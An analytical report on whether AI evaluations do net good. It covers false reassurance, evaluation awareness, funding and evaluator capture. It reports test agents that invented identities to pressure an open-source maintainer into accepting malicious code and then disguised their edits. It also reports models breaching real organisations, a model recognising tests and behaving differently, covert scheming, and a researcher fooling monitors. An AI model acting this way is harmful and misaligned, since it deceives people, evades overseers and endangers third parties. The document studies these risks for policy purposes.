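Good assumed that people interpret evidence correctly. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by Geanakoplos, who traced failures of Good's theorem to mistakes such as taking a signal at face value and wishful thinking. Good also assumed exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to people whose beliefs are imprecise, and nobody has a precise figure for how dangerous the next AI model will be.

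Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful observer can go wrong if she can't tell exactly what she has observed. Suppose a clock has a single hand that can point in 60 unmarked directions, and a glance narrows the direction only to three neighbours. If the hand points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes 67% confident that the number is even, though it is odd. At every position, looking makes her more confident in the wrong answer, so she would bet better without looking. Philosophers dispute whether the case works as described. But an evaluator who watches a model behave well faces a similar problem, since she may not know whether she has seen good behaviour or a model that detected the test.

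The harm a weak test does also depends on what would have happened without it. If the developer was going to release the model anyway, the public loses £10 million on average with no test and £4.6 million with the 30% test. The loss is smaller, even though everybody overrates the test, because some dangerous models are no longer released. False reassurance therefore does harm when people would otherwise have been cautious. Developers usually release their models, so weak tests before release may well do more good than harm. A misleading result does more harm when a legislature is considering a strict law or a company is considering a pause.

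Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 units in the worked model, ten times the value of a timely warning, and that people would have been cautious without the test. A 30% test passes a dangerous model 14% of the time, so overrating it leads to an average loss of 14 units, ignoring the benefits of releasing safe models. The harm, h, then reaches the limit of 3.8 if there is a 27% chance that people overrate the test this badly. Such a mistake doesn't seem unlikely.

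### Rivals, and risks taken because a test exists

Good's theorem is about one person deciding alone, but several companies and governments with different goals use AI test results. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem's guarantee fails in games where people's actions change the probabilities they face.

*Racing to the precipice* models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and skimp on safety to win. In the model, danger increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Published test scores could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. American frontier developers are usually close, so harder competition is probably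 the effect to worry about now. These are stylised models, though, and companies already learn a lot about their rivals by using their products.

A developer and the public can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the developer would gain the whole £10 million from a safe model but lose only £20 million from a dangerous one, because other people would suffer the rest of the damage. It would then want to release any model with less than a 33% chance of being dangerous. That includes a model with a 15% chance of being dangerous after passing the weaker test, and the developer would have a reason to let the public think the chance was 7%.

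Ahmed and Salow stress another of Good's conditions, that making the observation must not affect anything the decision depends on. A developer might break this condition by training a riskier model because it expects testers to catch any problem. Suppose this raises the chance of danger from 20% to 30%, and the developer releases any model that passes. If the test catches 30% of dangerous models, the developer releases a dangerous model 21% of the time, compared with 20% if the test had never existed. If the test catches 70%, the figure still falls to 9%. It would be hard to prove that a developer had behaved this way, since it could always give other reasons for taking the risk.

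### What a clean result is worth

Whether people overrate tests depends partly on how much a clean result can show. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing a model's behaviour can never establish an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody can tell whether the testers have brought out its best. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one kind in a standard test. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

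Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at MIRI, think a clean result could in principle be some evidence that the risk of misuse is low. Testers would have to be better than criminals at finding dangerous uses. They can have advantages that criminals lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose those advantages if somebody steals the model. They also may not match a hostile government's experts.

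Clean results are much less informative about a model that acts on its own, because it might get more out of its abilities than any tester could. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that simpler, less dangerous abilities will reliably appear first as a warning, since the dangerous ones could arrive at the same time. So a clean result is least reliable for loss of control, one of the main dangers in a takeoff.

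Developers could help readers judge a reassuring result by explaining how they reached it. Critics who examined the 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that most didn't support the companies' safety claims. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but didn't explain why it still judged the model to be below its danger threshold. Anthropic referred to "thresholds" for many of its tests without saying what most of those thresholds meant.

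The critics also thought the companies' tests understated what their models could do. On a set of AI research tasks, a Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then raised it to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

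These reports are over a year old, and developers have since given outsiders more access. But METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that the complaint still has merit.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could lower a test's catch rate without the testers noticing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

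Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. Unprompted, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might do so without changing its behaviour. AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, suggest that what models say is a poor guide to what they recognise. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone counting only the mentions would think the problem was shrinking. The Information reports that mentions rose again with Mythos.

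Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic found such signs on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real conversations.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't, but the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, considered refusing, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that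 models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

OpenAI and Apollo got a more worrying result when they studied scheming. When researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it misbehaved covertly more often, and when they added such reasoning, it misbehaved less. So the effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

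Even a moderate effect of being tested can reverse a conclusion. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes 5% of the time in a test, below the safety limit of 10%. If being tested reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Repeating the same test many more times would not expose the problem. Averaging over tests and real use would not be enough either, because a model that always behaves well in tests and never in real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

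Models can also behave worse in a test because they realise that nothing real is at stake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved largely because they were thinking about how their test would be scored. But a model that wants to hide something has the most reason to behave well in a test, so testers should expect to catch such models least often, even though they are the most important to catch.

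Evaluators sometimes respond by refusing to give a result. Apollo could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's evaluation awareness made the results too hard to interpret, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Withholding a result is frustrating for people who wanted an answer, but it is much safer than reporting a clean result that Apollo didn't believe.

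### Who has to prove what

Some critics would object to the present system even if every test were accurate. In 2023, leading AI experts warned that AI might cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The critics think this is reason enough to stop dangerous research until developers prove it safe. They argue that evaluators instead assume developers may continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The public then has to find the danger, usually through charities or government bodies that test models for free.

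A related complaint is that accurate results can still mislead people about the future. If an evaluator announces that the latest model can't yet help anyone build a weapon, listeners may relax, although the important question is what next year's model will be able to do.

One reply is that evaluators aren't the reason the burden of proof falls on people who want new restrictions. In Britain and America, those people generally have to persuade legislators to act, and closing AISI tomorrow would not oblige OpenAI to prove anything. A law can shift the burden to companies, as the American drug law of 1962 did, but enforcing it still requires testers.

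In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a law of this kind for AI. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify them, and have outside experts review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, development would have to stop. The developer would therefore bear the burden of proof, and would use tests to help meet it. This suggests that the burden-of-proof argument is about the rules for using tests, and gives little reason to have fewer testers. The critics are right, however, that testing does harm if governments accept it in place of such rules.

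### Has testing reassured anybody?

Evaluators have mostly avoided overclaiming. AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to call any system "safe". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure results generalise much beyond the particular settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that accuracy is getting worse as systems become more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they think nobody is watching.

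They still see some value in the results. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue any goal far beyond their immediate task, which he called "really good news". He may be right, but someone could repeat his claim without the word "current" and make it seem to cover future models too.

It is harder to establish whether officials or the public have been too trusting. Good evidence would be a minister who dropped a restriction because of a clean test result, or a survey showing that people trusted a model more after hearing it had been tested. The White House Accord is suggestive because, according to NPR, it signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. The companies' pledge to work with outside evaluators was therefore part of what the government offered the public instead of rules. But the president may have opposed regulation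 anyway, and the Accord contained a promise to test rather than a clean result.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it trusted and had to suspend the model within days because of a reported jailbreak. If Anthropic's own tests were part of the reason for that trust, they briefly gave the developer false reassurance, but they clearly did not reassure the officials who restricted the model.

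Although neither case proves the objection, both make the harm easier to picture, because a test may reassure the developer's executives, or politicians who would rather not pass a law, more often than it reassures the general public.

### How evaluators can limit the harm

Most of these criticisms don't apply when a test finds a danger. In the first example, finding something raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 100%, however many other dangerous models the test would have missed. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly distinguish between kinds of claim. If models behave differently under test, a claim that a model *can* do something still holds, a claim about how often it does something becomes weaker, and a claim that bad behaviour stays below some limit may be false.

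Evaluators could therefore publish the dangers they find and never certify a model as safe. This helps, but readers notice when a report lists no dangers, and a developer can advertise that an outside body tested the model. Evaluators also have to describe how hard they looked.

Reporting standards address that problem. AEF-1 includes questions about the conditions of a test and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Because SecureBio disclosed that it had only four business days with Astra, readers can give its results less weight than those of a full evaluation. In terms of the example, they would assume a catch rate closer to 30% than to 70%. Vishwarupe and colleagues go further with an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor compares a model's behaviour in test-like and ordinary-looking settings, then restricts the published claim to what the comparison supports.

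Another approach is to stop the model from acting on its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting activity inside the model, they made it behave under test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, though they knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained it in. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which most evaluators don't have.

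A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with the evidence and assumptions laid out so others can challenge them. Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions that a safety case based on tests needs. The testers must have considered every important route to harm. A model that fails their test tasks must also be unable to do the dangerous activities those tasks stand in for. The testers must also have brought out the model's full ability.

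Suppose each of these three assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, so that all three hold only 51% of the time. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models when all three hold and none otherwise, its overall catch rate is 36%, and a clean result leaves a 14% chance of danger rather than 7%. A developer could reasonably believe each assumption and still underestimate the danger by a factor of two. Writing the assumptions down makes this error easier to see.

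Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can currently justify the assumptions behind safety cases for models that act autonomously. A regulator that agreed would have to reject nearly every such case and halt development. If it accepted weak cases because a halt was politically impossible, those cases would give false reassurance and be more persuasive than a test score.

### Does fast progress make the harm worse?

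Fast progress probably increases the harm from false reassurance. Developers and officials may keep relying on a clean result after the model it describes has been replaced. Evaluators have less time for each test, so they catch less, and newer models seem better at recognising tests. Barnett and Thiergart add that if AI systems take over AI research, human evaluators may no longer understand the work well enough to know which abilities to test for.

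These problems compound. Suppose a government came to trust a test when the test caught 70% of dangerous models and 20% of new models were dangerous. A few months later, the test catches only 30%, and 40% of new models are dangerous. A model that passes now has a 32% chance of being dangerous, but a government using the old figures would still put the chance at 7%. In a slow takeoff, somebody would probably discover the error and publish a correction, but if takeoff lasted only weeks, the government might make its most important decision before that happened.

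There is some reason to expect less harm from false reassurance. Developers in a close race might press ahead whatever the tests found, in which case a clean result would change very little. Rapid progress might also frighten people enough that they distrust reassuring results.

Suppose h is 0.5 units in a slow takeoff, 2 in a fast one and 4 in a very fast one. The average, weighted by the chances in the worked model, is 1.8, less than half the limit of 3.8. Building early is still the better choice overall, although it loses 5 units in a very fast takeoff. But this assumes that evaluators always have access and that somebody always acts on their warnings. With an average h of 1.8, building early is better only if the chance of both is above 50%, compared with 30% when h was 1.

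People who ignore warnings may ignore clean results too, which would make h smaller. The investment looks worst if they ignore only the warnings, for example if a developer publicises every clean result and quietly disregards any warning.

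## What evaluation costs in diverted resources and testing accidents

Even a test that misleads nobody takes money and skilled people's time. The opportunity-cost objection is that these would do more good elsewhere, for example in alignment research, computer security or campaigns for binding rules. Answering it requires comparing what the next $10 million, or the next researcher, would achieve in each kind of work, not just showing that evaluation has been useful on average.

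### How much money testing gets

Most of the main testing bodies have recently received more money, or have been promised it.

| Organisation | Earlier funding | Latest funding |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million in 2025/26 | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 |
| CAISI | About $11 million in fiscal year 2026 | $28 million requested for fiscal year 2027 |
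| METR | About $17 million from one project in 2024 | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 |
| Epoch AI | $8.5 million from its main funder in April 2025 | $22.7 million from the same funder in October 2026 |
| MIRI, for comparison | $3.4 million from a fundraiser that began in December 2025 | Two more large gifts by June 2026, one of them $10 million |

In its plan for AISI, the British science ministry intended the £60 million a year to maintain AISI's existing work (DSIT, 2025). If the government spreads the extra £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget will rise to £100 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* already called AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI.

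Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.85 billion and allocated $10 million of it (about 0.5%) to CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $11 million and describes a request for $28 million, which Congress had not approved when Gates and Szakal presented the update in June.

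METR's 2024 figure is its share of a $38 million project with the research organisation RAND, announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Updates* gives the $71 million, which may cover several years of work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. These grants also support Epoch's work outside testing. The figures for MIRI, which wants an international halt to frontier development, come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

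In Britain, funding for testing and its alternatives grew together. The Budget that promised AISI £120 million also included £165 million for biosecurity, £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. In the United States, the budget request would add $17 million for CAISI but cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about $115 million. Some of CAISI's extra money would also go on promoting American AI abroad and analysing Chinese models. So more American testing of dangerous capabilities may come at the expense of other scientific work, and that testing would receive less than the full $17 million.

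### Where the testers come from

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. The new commitments come to about $2.2 million for each of those 32 people. METR will spend some of the money on computing and on paying people to attempt its tasks, but it can probably afford to hire many more researchers.

How much evaluation takes away from other safety research depends on where its researchers come from. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions recruits from leading PhD programmes. METR's technical staff now also include Ryan Greenblatt, who came to the July investigation from Redwood Research. If he has moved permanently, Redwood has lost a researcher to METR. But safety research loses nothing if METR hires an engineer who would otherwise have made models more capable at a frontier developer.

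A new tester can also reduce other testers' work. METR has published Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. An engineer who improves Hawk may therefore do more good than one who writes another set of questions for a model that will be out of date in a year.

More money can improve the tests too. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports AISI's July 2026 warning that cheap tests can understate what models can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a larger computing budget reveals that a supposedly safe model can break into a bank, the last $100,000 spent on the test was worth more than the first. Extra money is therefore probably better spent on testing the most capable models thoroughly than on adding another organisation that tests them lightly.

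### Does evaluation crowd out campaigning?

Some critics think evaluation has drawn money and attention away from the campaign for laws that would stop dangerous AI development. They say it has become the usual choice for people who want to work on both technology and policy, and that it suits employees and donors who worry about human extinction but would rather not say so in public.

If the critics are right that staff at the testing bodies avoid mentioning extinction at work, closing those bodies would not produce many campaigners, because such people are unlikely to start lobbying Parliament about it. Some of the money might not move to campaigning either, since METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which might never pay for a campaign to ban superintelligence.

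Other donors do face a choice between METR and MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of gifts to MIRI, and METR has received money on its recommendation. MIRI's fundraiser reached only 57% of its $6 million goal. Even counting the later $10 million gift, METR raised about five times as much as MIRI did. An extra $1 million would therefore expand MIRI's budget by a much larger proportion than METR's, though the gap doesn't prove that METR took money from MIRI.

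Defenders reply that evaluators have helped to pass laws, including the EU's AI Act and the laws in California and New York. METR's best claim to influence is that in 2023 it promoted policies under which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable. Many developers adopted such policies, and California now requires large developers to publish theirs. The European AI Office also pays METR for advice on loss of control, so some evaluators' time goes directly into implementing a law.

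But METR presented its idea as a first step that companies could take themselves, and California's law doesn't forbid building a dangerous model. Evaluators may have helped bring about disclosure laws while doing little for the bans that the critics want. Their work crowded out a ban only if one was achievable, and nobody can observe what the same people would have accomplished by campaigning for it.

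Campaigners also need evidence. Some say they find Palisade Research's work on models that resist shutdown, and Anthropic's finding that models may resort to blackmail, more useful than anything the specialist evaluators publish. These results also come from testing, but they are easier to explain to a legislator than a time horizon of 11.3 hours. A donor who accepts the critics' argument might therefore fund a different kind of testing rather than none.

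Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* suggests that more testing could weaken the case for rules. It lists the "normalization of inaction" among four threats to the role of evaluations in policy. If evaluators keep publishing alarming results and nobody responds, officials may learn to ignore them. The Belfer Center's figures suggest that inaction has been common. If-then commitments would reduce this danger. If officials can't name anything they would do about a bad result, the money for testing is probably better spent on something else.

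### The next $10 million

Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend and expects takeoff to begin in two years. She could fund another testing team, better computer security at developers, or a campaign for a law that makes developers wait 60 days between models. For simplicity, suppose also that takeoff is either slow or very fast.

In a slow takeoff, the testing team can give many timely warnings, which we value at 6 units. In a very fast takeoff, it can do little more than test safeguards, which we value at 1 unit. We value better security at 4 units in a slow takeoff and 3 in a very fast one, because a very fast takeoff gives thieves less time to steal a model.

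Suppose the campaign raises the chance of passing the law by five percentage points. The law is worth only 20 units in a slow takeoff, because legislators could still pass it after the danger became obvious. In a very fast takeoff, the law would have to be in place beforehand, but it could lengthen the takeoff from weeks to months, so we value it at 100. The campaign is therefore worth 1 unit in a slow takeoff and 5 in a very fast one.

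| Use of the money | Slow takeoff | Very fast takeoff | Average, if a very fast takeoff has chance q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another testing team | 6 | 1 | 6 − 5q |
| Better security | 4 | 3 | 4 − q |
| Campaign for a compulsory wait | 1 | 5 | 1 + 4q |

With these invented numbers, the testing team is the best choice if the donor puts the chance of a very fast takeoff below 50%. Security is best between 50% and 60%, and the campaign is best above 60%. In a very fast takeoff, the campaign ranks first, security second and the testing team third, and in a slow takeoff that order is reversed.

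The ranking is just as sensitive to how much testing others already do. If METR and AISI would do half of the new team's work anyway, the team is worth only 3 units in a slow takeoff and 0.5 in a very fast one, and security ranks above it whatever the donor believes about takeoff speed. Similarly, if $10 million raises the chance of a law by one percentage point instead of five, the campaign never ranks above security.

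Alignment research is harder to fit into the table because its value depends heavily on when takeoff begins. A three-year project would be worth very little if takeoff began in two years, but a shorter one might produce a method that developers could use at any takeoff speed.

A law that makes developers wait achieves little if nobody can check that they are waiting or test their models in the meantime. So for a donor, campaigning for such a law looks better than funding another testing team only where enough testers already exist to make the law work. That may be true in Britain but isn't in most countries.

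For an individual, the comparison depends on skills. A biologist who knows how people misuse viruses may be very valuable to a testing team but a mediocre lobbyist. Someone who has spent ten years in Congress should probably work on legislation, even if she thinks a slow takeoff is more likely.

### When tests attack real people

Winter and Bullock thought good testing was unlikely to contribute to harm, and the downsides they worried about did not include the tests themselves. In 2026, models being tested attacked Hugging Face and several other outside targets.

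On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Eastern Eye reported that Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model.

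AISI's accident is especially useful for judging the risk from testing accidents, because it happened at a government institute with experienced staff and the *Incident Report* describes it in detail. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

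In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material left for them.

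The agents' actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Neither had agreed to take part in a government experiment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

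Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI recorded none in the 44 runs with the other five models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos agent, and agents copied one another, so these percentages are poor predictors of what will happen in the next test. They do show how a setup that caused no trouble with some models could become dangerous with another.

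### Why AISI didn't prevent it

Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because AISI hadn't thought models with alignment training needed to be told. But bad instructions don't explain every case, since some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

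A deeper cause was that AISI's safety rules were out of date. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In a fast takeoff, evaluators would have to reconsider such rules every few weeks, while under the most pressure to finish tests quickly. Accidents would therefore probably be more likely, and the agents causing them would be more capable.

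AISI has since decided that staff must justify giving a test internet access. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action while a test runs, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also auditing past tests and arranging an independent review by METR. Eastern Eye reports that AISI suspended further tests of Mythos and informed Britain's cybersecurity and data protection authorities.

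These precautions reduce the value of some tests. A human attacker can use the whole internet, so an agent tested without it may fail at something it could do in real life. Evaluators can build an imitation of the internet instead, but this costs money, and a model may recognise the imitation. Suspending tests of Mythos also meant that AISI learned less about the model that had behaved worst.

AISI argues that its job is to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. The finding was valuable because AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people without being prompted. But AISI also calls the setting "a controlled evaluation", which overstates the control, since the agent's targets included people outside the institute and nobody was watching it in real time. AISI could have learned much of the same from an agent that only believed it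 was writing to real maintainers.

### How much do accidents weaken the case?

Developers would run dangerous tests even if no outside evaluators existed, as Anthropic's accidents show. Similar incidents also happen outside tests. AFP reported that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Closing AISI would have prevented its own accident, but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

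Outside testing adds some risk of its own. Each new evaluator is another place where people run powerful models without their usual filters, and another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and that outsiders later probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, and the stolen key worked only for public models. A key to an unreleased model without filters would have been much more useful to a criminal. After the summer's incidents, METR also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone.

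In the worked model, accidents add to h, the average harm from misleading results. With h at 1.8 units, building early still had an advantage of 2 units, assuming reliable access and a response to every warning. If the worst accident would do 100 units of harm, a 2% chance that the new testing capacity caused one would cancel that advantage. The accidents of 2026 were far less serious. But a testing body would find it hard to show that the chance of such a disaster was safely below 2%, particularly with models that don't exist yet.

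The risk also varies greatly between tests. Letting a model hack with live internet access can harm strangers in ways that asking it biology questions on an isolated computer can't. A government worried about accidents could fund the safer tests freely and require a second institution to approve the riskiest setups. That might add a few days to the decision lag, which would be acceptable in a slow takeoff but a serious drawback in one lasting three weeks.

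### Can good tests speed up AI?

A test can also help developers build more capable models. Engineers find it much easier to improve an ability they can measure, and if a task is scored automatically, they can train a model on it by rewarding success. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. A company that wanted a better programming agent could train it on such tasks.

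Most tests probably benefit developers little, because developers can afford to write far more tasks than evaluators can. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems doesn't appear to have helped its models, and the SWE-bench Verified problems that leaked into training data may have raised scores on that test without making the models much better programmers.

Evaluators are more likely to speed up AI development when they measure something developers don't yet know how to measure, such as good judgement in research, which is also the ability that matters most for takeoff. A reliable new test of it would give governments a much better warning, but developers could also use it as a much better target. Keeping the tasks secret helps, though developers could still copy the method.

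Suppose such a test shortened a six-month takeoff by 10%, or about 18 days. A government with a two-month decision lag would still have over three months left after its first response, so its testers would lose little. But alignment researchers would also lose 18 days, and they might need the time more.

Tests of monitoring have a subtler version of the same problem. In METR's March exercise at Anthropic, a researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Fixing the weaknesses makes Anthropic's agents safer to use, but it may also make the company willing to give them more of its research work, which would speed up the next model. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the monitoring improves faster than the agents do.

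## The objection that developers will capture the evaluators

An evaluator who spends months helping a developer improve its monitoring may start to see things the way the developer does. Some critics fear something worse, that evaluators will protect developers' interests while the public still thinks of them as independent.

### What counts as capture

Capture means that an evaluator serves the interests of the companies it tests rather than the public's. Other failures can look the same from outside. Imagine four evaluators who test the same model and all fail to report that it deceives its users:

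- Evaluator A saw the deception but left it out, because it wanted to be invited back to test the next model.
- Evaluator B relied on the developer for computing power, looked hard for deception, and published everything it found.
- Evaluator C never looked, because its staff sincerely agreed with the developer that biological weapons mattered more.
- Evaluator D had a bug in its scoring program.

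Only A is captured. B is dependent, which makes capture possible but doesn't prove it. C shares the developer's outlook, and D made an honest error. Each failure needs a different remedy. New funding won't fix D's error, and C needs colleagues who disagree with it.

Outsiders can rarely see an evaluator's motives, but they can check whether its mistakes tend to favour the developer. Honest mistakes should do so about half the time. If honest mistakes led an evaluator to correct ten reports, the chance that nine or more of the mistakes had favoured the developer would be only about 1%. An evaluator that shared the developer's outlook could produce that pattern just as easily as a captured one.

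More testing doesn't remove a bias towards the developer. In their model of how tests lose value, Esposito and Zhang show that better questions reduce the random error in a score but not any systematic bias. They were thinking of problems such as leaked questions, but a tendency to favour the developer would have the same effect. Ten evaluators who share that tendency could therefore agree closely and all be wrong.

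### Who pays

When a company chooses and pays its own examiner, lenient examiners get more work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors believed the ratings.

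Accenture's work for Anthropic is the closest AI example. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture agreed in December 2025 to train 30,000 consultants for that purpose, days after announcing a similar partnership with OpenAI. A finding that frightened customers away from Claude could cost Accenture business.

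On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition, though this isn't evidence that it has softened a finding. Anthropic itself says the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

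METR's policy is to take no money from AI companies or their executives, which would rule out a fee for the Hugging Face investigation. But METR did use free computing credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues consider credits a weaker basis for independence than a charitable grant, because the provider can withdraw them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding policy doesn't fully address his concern, since it covers AI companies and their executives but not investors. But METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which is hard to explain if METR is protecting Anthropic.

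### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the factory hires and pays. Auditors need technical qualifications, can lose their licence for false reports, and can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

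*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, about half of which were randomly chosen for new rules. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

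Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers. The repeat measurements, or back-checks, showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to find out the truth. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

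Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued.

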